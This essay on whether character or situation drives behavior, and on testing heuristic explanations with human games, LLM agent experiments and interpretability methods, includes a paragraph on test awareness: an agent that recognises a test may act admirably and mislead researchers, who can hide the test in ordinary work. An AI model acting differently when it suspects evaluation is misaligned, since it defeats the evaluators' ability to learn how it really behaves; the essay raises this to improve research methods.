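This works because each result reflects both influences that affect the child on every test and influences specific to that test. With a correlation of 0.23 between tests, the common part makes up 23 percent of the variation and the specific part 77 percent. If the specific parts are unrelated, averaging nine tests reduces their contribution to 77/9, or about 8.6, while the common part stays at 23. The common part then makes up 73 percent of the remaining variation.

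Both sides can cite the same study. The fact that a girl once kept a coin is little help in predicting whether she will cheat in Tuesday's spelling test, but the results of nine tests can help a teacher a lot in predicting which children will cheat most often over the year. Many of Gigerenzer's examples are single decisions, such as whether to register as a donor, and for those the lower figure is more relevant. But he also uses marriage as an example, and a marriage involves thousands of decisions.

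Averaging doesn't make any child more consistent, though, and the 77 percent may not be random. Hartshorne and May found that copying from an answer key on one test correlated at nearly 0.8 with doing so on a similar test months later. So a child could copy whenever she had the key but never steal. Her behavior would be stable, but only within a narrow range of situations.

### Narrow habits and broad traits

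The psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed this kind of evidence in 1968 and concluded that personality measures seldom correlated above about 0.30 with behavior in a particular situation. The philosopher John Doris used such findings in *Lack of Character* (2002) to argue that few people have broad virtues such as honesty or compassion. He accepted that people have "local" traits, such as being honest in exams.

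One of Doris's best-known examples is a 1972 experiment by Alice Isen and Paula Levin. Of 16 people who found a dime in a public telephone, 14 helped a woman pick up papers she had dropped, compared with only 1 of 25 who found nothing. Other researchers soon failed to reproduce the effect, so it is weak evidence. In 1983, David Funder and Daniel Ozer made a more useful comparison by converting the results of several famous experiments, including Milgram's and the one with the hurried seminary students, into correlations of around 0.4. By this measure, the effects of situations were somewhat larger than Mischel's limit for personality, but not far larger. The comparison also favors situations, because the researchers had designed those experiments to have large effects.

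Mischel never claimed that people have no stable characteristics. In 1994 he, Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright reported on children they had observed for six weeks at a summer camp. Some became aggressive when other children teased them but not when adults warned them, and others did the reverse. These patterns tended to recur.

A heuristic could produce a pattern like this. A boy who follows tit-for-tat would be nasty only to children who had just teased him. Averaging his behavior into a single score for aggressiveness loses the information that would reveal his rule. Averaging is a good method if the differences between situations are noise, but not if they are what the theory is meant to explain.

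### Cooperation in different games

Economic games let researchers observe the same person in several situations. In 2014 Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand collected thousands of decisions from over 1,400 people. Those who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, and the link was about as strong when the decisions were made an average of four months apart. Cooperators were also more helpful in a task outside the games. The researchers called this general tendency the "cooperative phenotype". It was unrelated to people's willingness to punish those who broke a norm, so it didn't include everything we might call good behavior.

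*Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (2017) found that cooperation was stable across settings and over time among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. This is strong evidence that people differ in how much they cooperate but, as the study acknowledges, games can't show whether the stability comes from people's genes or their environments. A generous person may have grown up among people who rewarded generosity. Her environment would then be important, but it would be her past environment, which still affects how she behaves in her present one.

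The two influences can also appear in the same experiment. In *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* (2023), people made decisions in ten situations involving generosity, trust, trustworthiness and the like. They were consistent within and across situations when they didn't know who their partners were. In another part of the experiment, they saw photographs of their partners and cooperated more with those whose faces other people had judged generous or trustworthy. They were responding to a cue, as Gigerenzer would expect, but the cue was misleading, because the partners who attracted more cooperation weren't more cooperative themselves.

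The broadest evidence about personality comes from *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020), which combined 770 studies of 51 traits and six games. Correlations between traits and behavior ranged from −0.18 to 0.26, so even the most predictive trait accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in behavior. A smaller meta-analysis of 15 studies, *Personality and prosocial behavior*, linked generous behavior to agreeableness and openness but not to the other three Big Five traits.

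According to Thielmann and colleagues, the same trait matters in some games and not others because situations differ in what they "afford", or give people the chance to express. A person's trust in strangers can affect whether she sends money to someone who may not return it, but it has no obvious role when she divides money with someone who has no say. For several traits, correlations with behavior differed between games as this theory predicted. That supports Gigerenzer's view that character shows itself in interaction with the environment, but the theory relies on traits as well as situations.

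Most of this research measures how much people give, not the rule they follow. Stefan Volk, Christian Thöni and Winfried Ruigrok came closer to measuring rules in 2012. Over five months, they repeatedly asked the same people how much they would contribute to a common pool depending on what the others contributed. The overall mix of free riders and people who matched the others' contributions hardly changed. Individuals were less stable than the group, but their earlier answers still predicted their later ones fairly well.

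### From games to ordinary life

Someone who gives generously in a laboratory might not do so elsewhere. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, tested whether such games predicted everyday helping among 363 people in London. Participants played several games and returned another day for an unrelated task. As they left, an assistant made one request of each person, either to help carry boxes, lend a phone, or give money to a charity or the laboratory. Most of the correlations between decisions in the games were statistically significant, but only one of the 48 correlations between a game and a request was. Chance would produce about two at the usual 5 percent threshold. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab* reports a similar result from the published version of the study, in which one of 40 correlations was significant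 and none were after correcting for the number of tests.

The study was better at ruling out a strong link than a weak one. Between 44 and 73 people faced each request, and with 50 people a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. For the request to carry boxes, 88 percent agreed, which left little variation for any game to predict. The published version added a meta-analysis of earlier research, and *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) gives its average correlation as 0.14. The table compares this with the figures that Thielmann and colleagues report.

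| What researchers compare | Correlation |
|---|---|
| A person's behavior in the same game on two occasions | about 0.70 to 0.80 |
| Her behavior in two different games | about 0.40 |
| A personality trait and her behavior in games | −0.18 to 0.26 |
| Her behavior in a game and outside the laboratory | 0.14 on average |

Consistency therefore falls as the two situations become less alike. If the games and the field differ too much, making them more alike should improve prediction. Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested this with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with a passive recipient. In successive versions, they made the recipient someone in real need, had players earn the money first, and had them meet someone face to face. The game became much better at predicting whether people gave to a charity collector on campus, but no better at predicting whether the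 same people would follow a link about volunteering in an email a few weeks later. If these choices reflected a general trait of generosity, both predictions should have improved.

The defenders of character have good evidence from the same two researchers. Navarro-Martínez and Wang (2023) recorded people's helpful acts for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. A single game was a poor guide to a single act, but the games predicted much better as the researchers combined more rounds and more acts. To see how large such a gain can be, suppose that a game has a correlation of r with each day's helpfulness, and that any two days have a correlation of s with each other. The game's correlation with the average of k days is then

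r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)s)

If r is 0.14 and s is 0.10, the correlation over 14 days is about 0.35. Both results can be true, because context helps to predict a particular act, and adding up many acts helps to identify who is generally helpful.

Researchers also have considerable freedom to choose which behavior a game ought to predict. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) examined 52 papers in leading economics journals and found that 34 connected their games to situations outside the laboratory, ranging from tipping to military action. A game's defenders can say it was never meant to predict the behaviors it fails to predict, and can easily find an analogy afterwards for those it does. Explaining a teenager's behavior by her peers allows similar freedom if the peers are chosen after seeing what she did.

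### A large gap between countries and stable ranks within them

Someone could accept all the evidence for stable differences and still agree with Gigerenzer about organ donors. Suppose that Danes and Swedes are equally willing to donate on average, and that we could rank the people in each country from most eager to most opposed. In Denmark, only the most eager 4 percent have signed up. In Sweden, everyone is a potential donor except the most opposed 14 percent, who have opted out. The top 4 percent would be donors in either country, the bottom 14 percent would be donors in neither, and the 82 percent in between would keep whichever status the law gave them by default. The difference in law would then explain the entire gap between the countries, while differences in willingness would explain which people in each country depart from the default.

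Whether the environment or stable differences between people explain more depends on which people are compared. In a sample with equal numbers of Danes and Swedes, the organ donation law would account for about 68 percent of the variation in donor status. Among Danes alone it would account for none, because they all live under the same law. Gigerenzer compares countries with opposite laws, so the environment has a large effect in his data. Psychologists who give everyone the same test keep the environment constant, so any systematic differences they find must come from the people.

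Nobody in the donor example changes rank when the law changes, but people should change rank in Gigerenzer's example of a marriage. A wife who follows tit-for-tat would be among the kindest wives if her husband were kind and among the nastiest if he were nasty, while a wife who is kind whatever her husband does would be among the kindest either way. Much of the evidence for the cooperative phenotype can't test this prediction, because it comes from games in which people play each partner only once and so never use more than tit-for-tat's opening move. Researchers could test it better by giving people a series of partners, some programmed to be kind and others nasty, and checking whether the same people were the kindest to both.

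In a 2015 paper, Laurent Bègue and colleagues studied a French version of Milgram's obedience experiment, staged as a television game show. Eight months after the show, they telephoned 66 of the contestants and measured their personalities in what looked like an opinion poll. The more agreeable and conscientious people had been willing to give *stronger* shocks. The study suggests that these traits, which most of us would want in a neighbor, can make someone more dangerous when a host politely tells her to hurt a stranger. The sample was small, but the result fits Gigerenzer's claim that the same disposition can be good or bad depending on the environment. It also means that an explanation that left out personality would have been less complete.

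### Do people take their rules from one task to another?

Gigerenzer could say that stable differences exist because people have different sets of heuristics, or try different ones first. For example, one person usually imitates her friends, while another divides things equally. This is plausible, but a researcher can come up with a rule to fit anyone's behavior. Saying that a man who keeps all his money in every game follows the rule "keep the money" only redescribes what he does. The explanation becomes testable if the researcher identifies a person's rule in one task and uses it to predict what that person does in another.

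There is good evidence that people differ consistently in how much they use a particular heuristic outside morality. In 2016, Martha Michalkiewicz and Edgar Erdfelder measured how much people relied on the recognition heuristic, for example by choosing the city they had heard of. People who relied on it heavily tended to do so again when the researchers tested them later, changed the subject of the questions, or showed pictures instead of names. But all the tasks called for the same sort of guess, so they don't show whether people who rely more on recognition also behave differently toward others.

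Lucas Molleman, Pieter van den Berg and Franz Weissing tested something closer to Gigerenzer's social rules in 2014. Participants played several kinds of games and could look up what others in their group had chosen or how much they had earned. The experiment recorded both what people looked up and what they chose. Some people concentrated on who was successful, while others ignored earnings and looked only at their peers' choices. Most tended to look for the same kind of information across games, which suggests that people have a lasting preference for imitating either the majority or the successful. However, people who looked at their peers' choices did not necessarily follow the majority, and the games were abstract enough that few players would have seen them as moral decisions.

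A theory that predicts how a group behaves may still fail to predict what each person in it does. In a 2011 study, Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann used two games to measure how much each person disliked inequality, then tried to predict how the same people would behave in other games. The measure predicted the group's overall behavior fairly well but individual behavior much worse. The researchers were testing a theory in which people maximize rather than use heuristics, but a theory of toolboxes could fail in the same way. If 40 percent of people imitate their peers in each of two tasks, the people who imitate in one task may not be the ones who imitate in the other.

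Some evidence suggests that a rule measured in a game can help explain conduct with real consequences. In a study published in 2010, Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld examined 49 groups in Ethiopia that managed forests together. They used a game to find out how many members of each group were conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others do. Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests, and their members spent more time on patrol. This is much more impressive than predicting behavior in one game from behavior in another. But the study compared groups, and people may have learned to cooperate conditionally because they belonged to a well-run group.

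The default heuristic would be a good rule to test, since Gigerenzer admits that nobody knows whether the same people use it for both moral and non-moral choices. A researcher could give each participant 20 everyday choices between two options, such as phone settings and insurance plans, and toss a coin to decide which option is the default. Someone who ignores defaults would end up with about 10 of the default options, and someone who always keeps them would end up with all 20. A few weeks later, the researcher would ask the same people whether they wanted to be organ donors, again with a random default.

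| Participant | If the default is to be a donor | If the default is not to be a donor |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps defaults | Donor | Not a donor |
| Ignores defaults and wants to donate | Donor | Donor |
| Ignores defaults and doesn't want to donate | Not a donor | Not a donor |

If people have one default heuristic for everything, the donor default should have a very large effect on those who kept nearly all 20 everyday defaults and almost none on those who kept about 10. If the donor default changes the donor rate by 40 percentage points in both groups, people's habits with phone settings don't explain what they do about organ donation. The researcher would also need to check that participants had read the questions, because someone who clicks through everything would keep the defaults in both tasks without following any rule about defaults. If the prediction still held, Gigerenzer would have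 good evidence for his second hypothesis. He would also have found a stable difference between people that affects their moral behavior, which is part of what the defenders of character claim.

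## Testing heuristic explanations on AI agents by their behavior

A researcher who gives people 20 everyday choices and later asks them about organ donation has to wait a few weeks between the two tasks, and some participants will still remember the first. She wouldn't have to wait with an AI agent, which is a language model (a computer program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) set up to take actions, such as answering email or dividing a budget. She can restart the same model with no memory of earlier tasks. She can also run thousands of copies and change one line of the instructions in half of them, so that any difference in behavior between the two halves must come from that line or from chance.

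A thousand copies of an AI agent are more like one person who answers the same question a thousand times, forgetting it each time, than like a thousand participants. The answers vary because models usually pick their words partly at random. Repeated answers of this kind are quite well suited to testing a theory of heuristics, because the theory is about how an individual decides. A researcher who can ask each person only once or twice has to average over people who may be using different rules.

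### Dividing twelve hours

Suppose two departments share a computer, and each has an AI agent. The agents take turns dividing each day's 12 hours of computing time. On the last day it is our agent's turn, and it can split the time equally or keep 9 hours and leave 3. Its instructions say that both departments need the computer, but not how to divide the time. Three facts vary:

- The form already has either the equal split or the 9–3 split filled in (the default).
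- Six of ten agents in other departments chose one of these splits, and four chose the other (the peers).
- The other agent either split the time equally on its last turn or kept 9 hours (the partner's last move).

The researcher sets each fact by a separate coin toss, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible situations. Before running the test, she writes down what each rule predicts. The table covers five of the situations. In the other three, two of the facts favor an equal split.

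| Rule | All three facts favor an equal split | Only the default does | Only the peers do | Only the partner's last move does | None do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the default | Equal | Equal | 9–3 | 9–3 | 9–3 |
| Imitate the peers | Equal | 9–3 | Equal | 9–3 | 9–3 |
| Tit-for-tat | Equal | 9–3 | 9–3 | Equal | 9–3 |
| Divide equally | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Add up the three facts, with equal weights | Equal | 9–3 | 9–3 | 9–3 | 9–3 |
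| Get the most hours | 9–3 | 9–3 | 9–3 | 9–3 | 9–3 |

On the last day, an agent that maximizes its own hours always keeps 9, because the other agent has no more turns to repay generosity. An agent using tit-for-tat copies its partner regardless of the future, so its choice on the last day can show which of the two rules an agent follows.

The weights don't have to be equal. Let L be 1 if the partner's last move favors an equal split and −1 if it doesn't, and let D be the same for the default. Let M be the number of peers who split equally minus the number who didn't. The researcher can estimate weights a, b and c in

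S = aL + bD + cM

P(equal split) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose the weights estimated from the eight situations are 2, 0.5 and 0.25. This agent responds mostly to its partner, so tit-for-tat with an error rate of 14 percent describes it almost as well as the weighted rule does. To compare the rules, the researcher takes the probability that each rule gave to what the agent did, and averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Lower scores are better. On average the weighted rule would score 0.38 and tit-for-tat 0.40.

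She therefore holds out some conditions in which all ten peers agree instead of six. If the partner kept 9 hours and the default is 9–3, but all ten peers split equally, then S = −2 − 0.5 + 2.5 = 0, and the weighted rule predicts an equal split in half the runs. Tit-for-tat still predicts one in 14 percent. Imitate-your-peers predicts an equal split whether six peers or ten chose it. If the agent splits equally in half the runs, the weighted rule scores 0.69 and tit-for-tat scores 1.06. If it does so in 14 percent, the weighted rule still scores 0.69 and tit-for-tat scores 0.40.

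Anyone who thinks the agent switches between heuristics can test that explanation too, but must first write down the rule by which the agent selects one. Existing studies have tested parts of this design.

### Doing nothing in moral dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested whether models share people's preference for inaction. According to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, they compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the greater good. When a moral rule conflicted with better consequences, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, more so than people did. A second study with 490 people replicated this result and also found that every model except GPT-4o tended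 to answer "no", even when the question was reworded without changing the physical action.

This looks like the default heuristic. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the preference for inaction more widely, with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a car has badly injured a deer, and a friend could kill it painlessly. The first question is whether to ask the friend to do it, and the second is whether to stop him when he is about to. An agent that chooses by outcome would act in one case and not in the other, while an agent that follows the default heuristic would do nothing in both. The table shows the results for five of the eight models.

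| Model | Does nothing both times | Acts both times | Prefers the same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

A model that always kept the default would score 100 percent in the first column, and one that answered at random would score 25, 25 and 50 percent. Gemma 3 12B does nothing far more often than chance, but Gemini 2.0 Flash leans toward acting. The figures also depend on which dilemmas Lee and colleagues chose. They kept those on which a model gave conflicting answers when it played a utilitarian, a Kantian and three other kinds of moral thinker. The eight models did nothing both times in about 30 percent of these dilemmas, but in only about 12 percent of a sample of the dilemmas they left out. So "do nothing if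 the case is hard" may be a better description than "keep the default", as long as the researcher separately measures how hard a case is.

In both deer questions, "no" means doing nothing, so a model with a habit of saying "no" would seem to prefer inaction. The study by Cheung and colleagues helps to reveal this weakness. Adding a question to which "yes" means doing nothing, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", would distinguish a preference for inaction from a habit of saying "no".

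Lee and colleagues also found that the preference for inaction changed with the instructions. On average, it fell when they told models to state a moral principle before answering, and rose when models had to give a tentative answer and then argue against it. A researcher who attributes a heuristic to a model therefore has to specify the instructions under which the model follows it.

### Which rule was GPT-4 following?

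Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older models play 1,224 games of ten rounds each. They then looked more closely at a prisoner's dilemma in which both players got 8 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, while a lone defector got 10 and the other player got nothing. One partner defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one. A tit-for-tat player would have retaliated once and then gone back to cooperating, but GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection.

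That looks like grim trigger, which defects forever after one defection. But win-stay, lose-shift produces the same moves. A player using this rule repeats her last move if it earned a high payoff and changes it otherwise. After cooperating and getting nothing, she switches to defection, which earns 10 points a round from this forgiving partner, so she keeps defecting. Against a partner who always defects, the two rules would produce different moves, because win-stay, lose-shift would cooperate every other round. Akata and colleagues included such a partner and report that GPT-4 mostly chose to defect, especially after the other player had defected, which fits grim trigger better.

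GPT-4 may also have been maximizing its points. Against the partner who defects once, tit-for-tat earns 74 points in ten rounds, grim trigger 90 and constant defection 95. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance how this partner would play, it defected from the start, which neither grim trigger nor tit-for-tat would do. When they told it instead that the other player might make mistakes, it began to cooperate again. It may have been following a rule of forgiving accidents, or it may have treated the remark as a hint about how to play.

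GPT-4's play in a coordination game counts against simple maximizing. The two players got points only if they chose the same option, 10 for the player who preferred it and 7 for the other. GPT-4's partner alternated between the options, so taking turns would have earned GPT-4 an average of 8.5 points a round. It kept choosing its preferred option and averaged 5. When the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move, it predicted correctly from the fifth round on, but it didn't use the pattern when choosing. It coordinated better when it had to predict the partner's move before each choice. Its failure to use the pattern otherwise is some evidence that it followed a heuristic, but doesn't show which one.

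Researchers have since used larger sets of explicit rules. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), the models' partners include 13 fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a version of tit-for-tat that forgives 10 percent of defections. With so many partners, two rules that produce the same moves against one will often produce different moves against another. *CoopEval* (2026) reports how often each model takes a given action after each possible last move by the other player. These frequencies help test for tit-for-tat, but the researcher also has to check that earlier moves make no further difference.

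*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes a more automatic method. The researchers simulated players using tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, constant cooperation or constant defection, and trained a program to recognize each rule. They then used the program to label AI agents' play, and analyzed only the labels it gave a probability above 90 percent. Leaving out the doubtful cases is sensible, but a confident label shows only that one rule fits better than the other three. Grim trigger isn't among the four, so the program might confidently label GPT-4's play against the partner who defected once as win-stay-lose-shift.

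Adding every conceivable rule doesn't solve the problem either. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) estimates how common six strategies are among people who play against an AI, and limits the list because the games are short and a longer list could overfit them. An AI agent can play thousands of games, so a researcher can use a longer list if she tests it on games she didn't use to create it.

### Centaur and the difference between prediction and process

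In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict human choices, using more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They tested the resulting model, Centaur, on participants it hadn't seen, using the same kind of score as in the twelve-hour experiment, where lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44 and the psychologists' own models 0.56. This is roughly like Centaur giving people's actual choices a probability of 64 percent and the psychologists' models giving them 57 percent. Centaur also predicted choices in some new experiments, including one on moral decisions.

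Binz and colleagues used the model Centaur to study take-the-best. In an earlier experiment, people had chosen between two products after seeing four experts' ratings of each. The researchers had another model, DeepSeek-R1, explain the choices, and it produced the rule that people count the good ratings and let the best expert break ties. This rule fit the choices better than take-the-best, tallying or weighing alone, but much worse than Centaur. On a measure of misfit that penalizes adjustable parameters, the rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the rule didn't, and found that people sometimes sided with a better expert against the majority. They then tried a weighted average of take-the-best and tallying, which scored 71.7. They concluded that people combine heuristics instead of weighing and adding the ratings.

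The equations don't support that conclusion. Binz and colleagues represent take-the-best by weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for the four experts, and tallying by four weights of 1. Averaging two sets of weights gives another set of weights. A mixture of 40 percent take-the-best and 60 percent tallying has weights of 1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65, while the "weighing and adding" strategy that the researchers rejected has weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Apart from random error, these two sets lead to the same choice unless the first and fourth experts favor one product and the second and third favor the other, in which case the rejected strategy has a tie. The equations also don't represent which ratings a person looks at or when she stops. The study is therefore good evidence of how much each expert's opinion counted, but it provides hardly any evidence about whether people used heuristics.

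Centaur itself provides even less information about the steps. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object that it models behavior without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. They argue that a theory of memory should rule out some results, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones, whereas a model like Centaur could learn to reproduce that result if it were in the data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a similar point about a task in which some people plan ahead and others repeat whatever was rewarded. Centaur reproduces this mix without any explicit mechanism for planning.

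Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur by removing information. On four tasks, Centaur still beat the psychologists' models with the instructions deleted or replaced by an order to always answer "J". On two of the four, it did so even when given only the person's earlier choices. This is possible because people's choices follow patterns. If someone repeats her last choice 80 percent of the time, a program using only this pattern would score 0.50.

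Centaur did best with the full text, so it was also using the context. Ignoring the instruction to answer "J" is not clearly a failure, since Centaur's job was to predict people who never received that instruction. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes a fair assessment that four tasks are too few to refute the broader program. But the test shows that a model can predict well from information that has little to do with how people understood the problem.

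Other critics point to results that no human would produce. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Marcel Binz himself told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur doesn't yet provide a theory of the mind. It is an as-if model but can still help researchers find choices that their own theories fail to predict.

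### Wording, familiar experiments and test awareness

Even a precise prediction can fail for reasons unrelated to the rule. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers can depend on whether the options are called "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgments could not be upheld. GPT-4's play in the prisoner's dilemma was more consistent. Akata and colleagues changed the order and names of the options and whether players earned points, dollars or coins. In almost all the variations, GPT-4 and the partner who defected once rarely cooperated.

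Researchers have begun to check this more systematically. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma that keeps the payoffs fixed while varying the agent's persona, the framing of the instructions and the format of its memory. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses a similar game with newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and specifies its comparisons in advance. In the twelve-hour experiment, the researcher could write 20 versions of the instructions, estimate the weights from ten and test the rules on the other ten.

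Both of those games use payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, which appear in many discussions of tit-for-tat. A model trained on those discussions may recognize the game and play the strategy recommended there. The problem is worse if researchers copy published materials word for word. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, for example, gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same dilemmas that people had answered in earlier studies. Some of those studies were still under review, so researchers could check whether the models resembled people more closely on dilemmas from the published ones.

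In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a version of DeepSeek-R1 plays 30 rounds against partners that include tit-for-tat and grim trigger. As another precaution, the instructions never name the game or the partner's strategy. A model might still recognize the game from its payoffs. The story about computing time is less familiar, and the researcher could retell it with nurses or delivery vans. If the agent copies its partner in the standard game but not in the new stories, it is probably repeating something from its training.

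An agent may also behave differently if the task looks like a test. A short message that lists a default, ten peers and a partner's last move resembles a psychology experiment more than office work. If the agent then does whatever seems most admirable, it may split the time equally in all eight situations, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it uses the equality heuristic. Asking the agent whether it suspected a test would be unreliable, because its answer could be wrong and the question itself suggests a test. It would be better to scatter the same facts through a long day's emails and spreadsheets in half the runs. If the default and the partner's last move affect the agent's choices there but not in the short version, the short version is poor evidence of how the agent works.

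Results about AI agents can also go out of date quickly. Akata and colleagues posted a first version of their study, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), two years before the journal published it, and companies released many newer models in between. In all three model families that Lee and colleagues compared, larger models were less likely than smaller ones to do nothing. A new version is therefore more like a different participant than the same participant at a later age. If a developer has released a model for download, researchers can at least keep a copy so that others can repeat the experiment on it.

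### What a positive result would show

Suppose tit-for-tat predicts the agent's choices best in the held-back conditions, in new wordings and in the long day's work. The researcher could then say that this version of the agent, with these instructions, behaves as if it copies its partner and ignores its peers, even when all ten agree. A company using the agent would learn that the agent treats a selfish partner selfishly, and that changing the default would make little difference. Gigerenzer's idea that the same rule can produce kind or nasty conduct would be true of this agent. But a weighted rule that gives the default and the peers no weight would predict the same choices, so the researcher would need evidence from inside the model to find out how the agent makes them.

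The result would be much weaker evidence about people. The model learned from what people wrote, including stories about revenge and textbooks on game theory, so it could imitate human reciprocity without sharing the process behind it. People often need time and effort to find information, while the agent gets all three facts in one message. The agent also doesn't risk losing friends if it keeps 9 hours. A researcher could use the agent to find the situations in which the rules' predictions differ most, then test those situations on pairs of office workers who actually share a computer.

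## Testing heuristic explanations on AI agents by their internal computations

A heuristic ignores some of the available information. A person who uses take-the-best stops looking for facts once she finds one that decides between the options, and an experimenter can watch her stop. A language model processes every word of its instructions before it answers, so it doesn't stop looking in that sense. But we can say it ignores a fact if changing that fact wouldn't affect its choice.

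Suppose an AI agent has to advise the volunteer who can help only one of two people. As before, only A is injured, and only B is alone and has asked for help. If the agent uses take-the-best, it chooses A because of the injury, regardless of who is alone. If it instead gives injury 4 points, being alone 2 and asking for help 1, A leads by 1 point, and would lead by 5 if A were alone instead of B. Under either rule, the agent favors A in both situations. But a language model gives each possible answer a probability, and under the weighted rule the larger lead should make A more probable.

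The table shows how the probability of choosing A should change when A becomes the one who is alone, instead of B. It assumes that an agent using take-the-best makes a mistake one time in ten, and that an agent using the weighted rule chooses A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−lead)).

| Rule | Only A is injured | Neither is injured |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 90% → 90% | 10% → 90% |
| Weighted (4, 2 and 1 points) | 73% → 99% | 5% → 73% |

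The researcher needs both columns because an agent may also fail to respond to a fact that it never registered. An agent that uses take-the-best has to respond to who is alone when nobody is injured, and stop responding to it when only A is injured.

A probability that is already high can't rise much, so the log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), are better for comparison. Under the weighted rule, the log-odds rise by 4 in both columns. Under take-the-best, they don't change in the first column and rise by about 4.4 in the second.

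A researcher could run this test just by editing the story so that A is the one who is alone. But the agent may then also treat A's injury as more dangerous, since nobody else is there to call an ambulance. It might become more likely to choose A even though it is deciding by the injury. By intervening inside the model, the researcher can try to change its record of who is alone without changing its record of the injury.

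### Probing and causal intervention

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word and passes them to the next layer. To probe for a cue, a researcher runs the model on thousands of stories, saves the activations, and trains a simple classifier to tell, using only the activations, whether A or B is alone. If the classifier succeeds on new stories, the model represents that cue.

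*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that even when a probe accurately reads information from inside a model, that information may not affect the model's output. Two studies of strategic games found large gaps between what models represented internally and what influenced their choices. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found internal representations of things like an opponent's strategy or hidden card, but altering them only weakly changed what the models did. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one model, Qwen2.5 base, strongly represented the incentive in a game, although its choices only weakly reflected it.

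To find out whether the model uses a cue, the researcher has to change the activations and see what happens. She can replace some of them with their average over many stories, which removes the information (ablation), or with activations from another story (patching). She can also push them in a chosen direction (steering). *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) tests directions associated with moral concerns by steering, with the formula

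h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction and α is the strength of the push. For the volunteer's problem, v could be the direction that best separates stories where A is alone from stories where B is alone. A weak push may do nothing and a very strong one may garble the output, so a failure to change the choice is little evidence by itself. The researcher should first show that the same push changes the choice when neither person is injured.

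### Swapping a state between two runs

Take-the-best also predicts that the first cue controls whether the second one matters. An interchange intervention can test this, because it replaces a state from one run of the model with the corresponding state from another:

1. Run the model on the original story, in which A is injured and B is alone.
2. Run it on a story in which neither is injured, and save the activations that seem to record whom the injury favors.
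3. Run the original story again with the saved activations in place of the original ones, and let the model finish.

The model is now processing a story in which A is injured, but its record of the injury comes from a story in which nobody is injured. Both rules predict that it will choose B, take-the-best because the next cue decides and the weighted rule because B now leads by 3 points. To tell the rules apart, the researcher needs a second swap. She takes the record of who is alone from a story in which A is alone, and inserts it with and without the first swap. Under take-the-best, the second swap should affect the choice only when the first has removed the injury, whereas under the weighted rule it should raise the log-odds by 4 either way.

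Researchers usually score such tests by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the proposed algorithm would give. That score can't distinguish these two rules, because with these points they always pick the same person, even after a swap, so the researcher also has to compare the probabilities.

### Narrow heuristics in arithmetic

The best-known evidence of heuristics inside language models comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models complete problems such as "226 − 68 =". They ran a model on one problem, replaced one component's activations with those from a second problem, and measured how far the probabilities shifted toward the second problem's answer. The components they identified this way accounted for 96 percent of Llama 3 8B's performance. In the later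 layers, where a probe could extract the answer, the model needed only about 1.5 percent of the neurons (single numbers in the list of activations).

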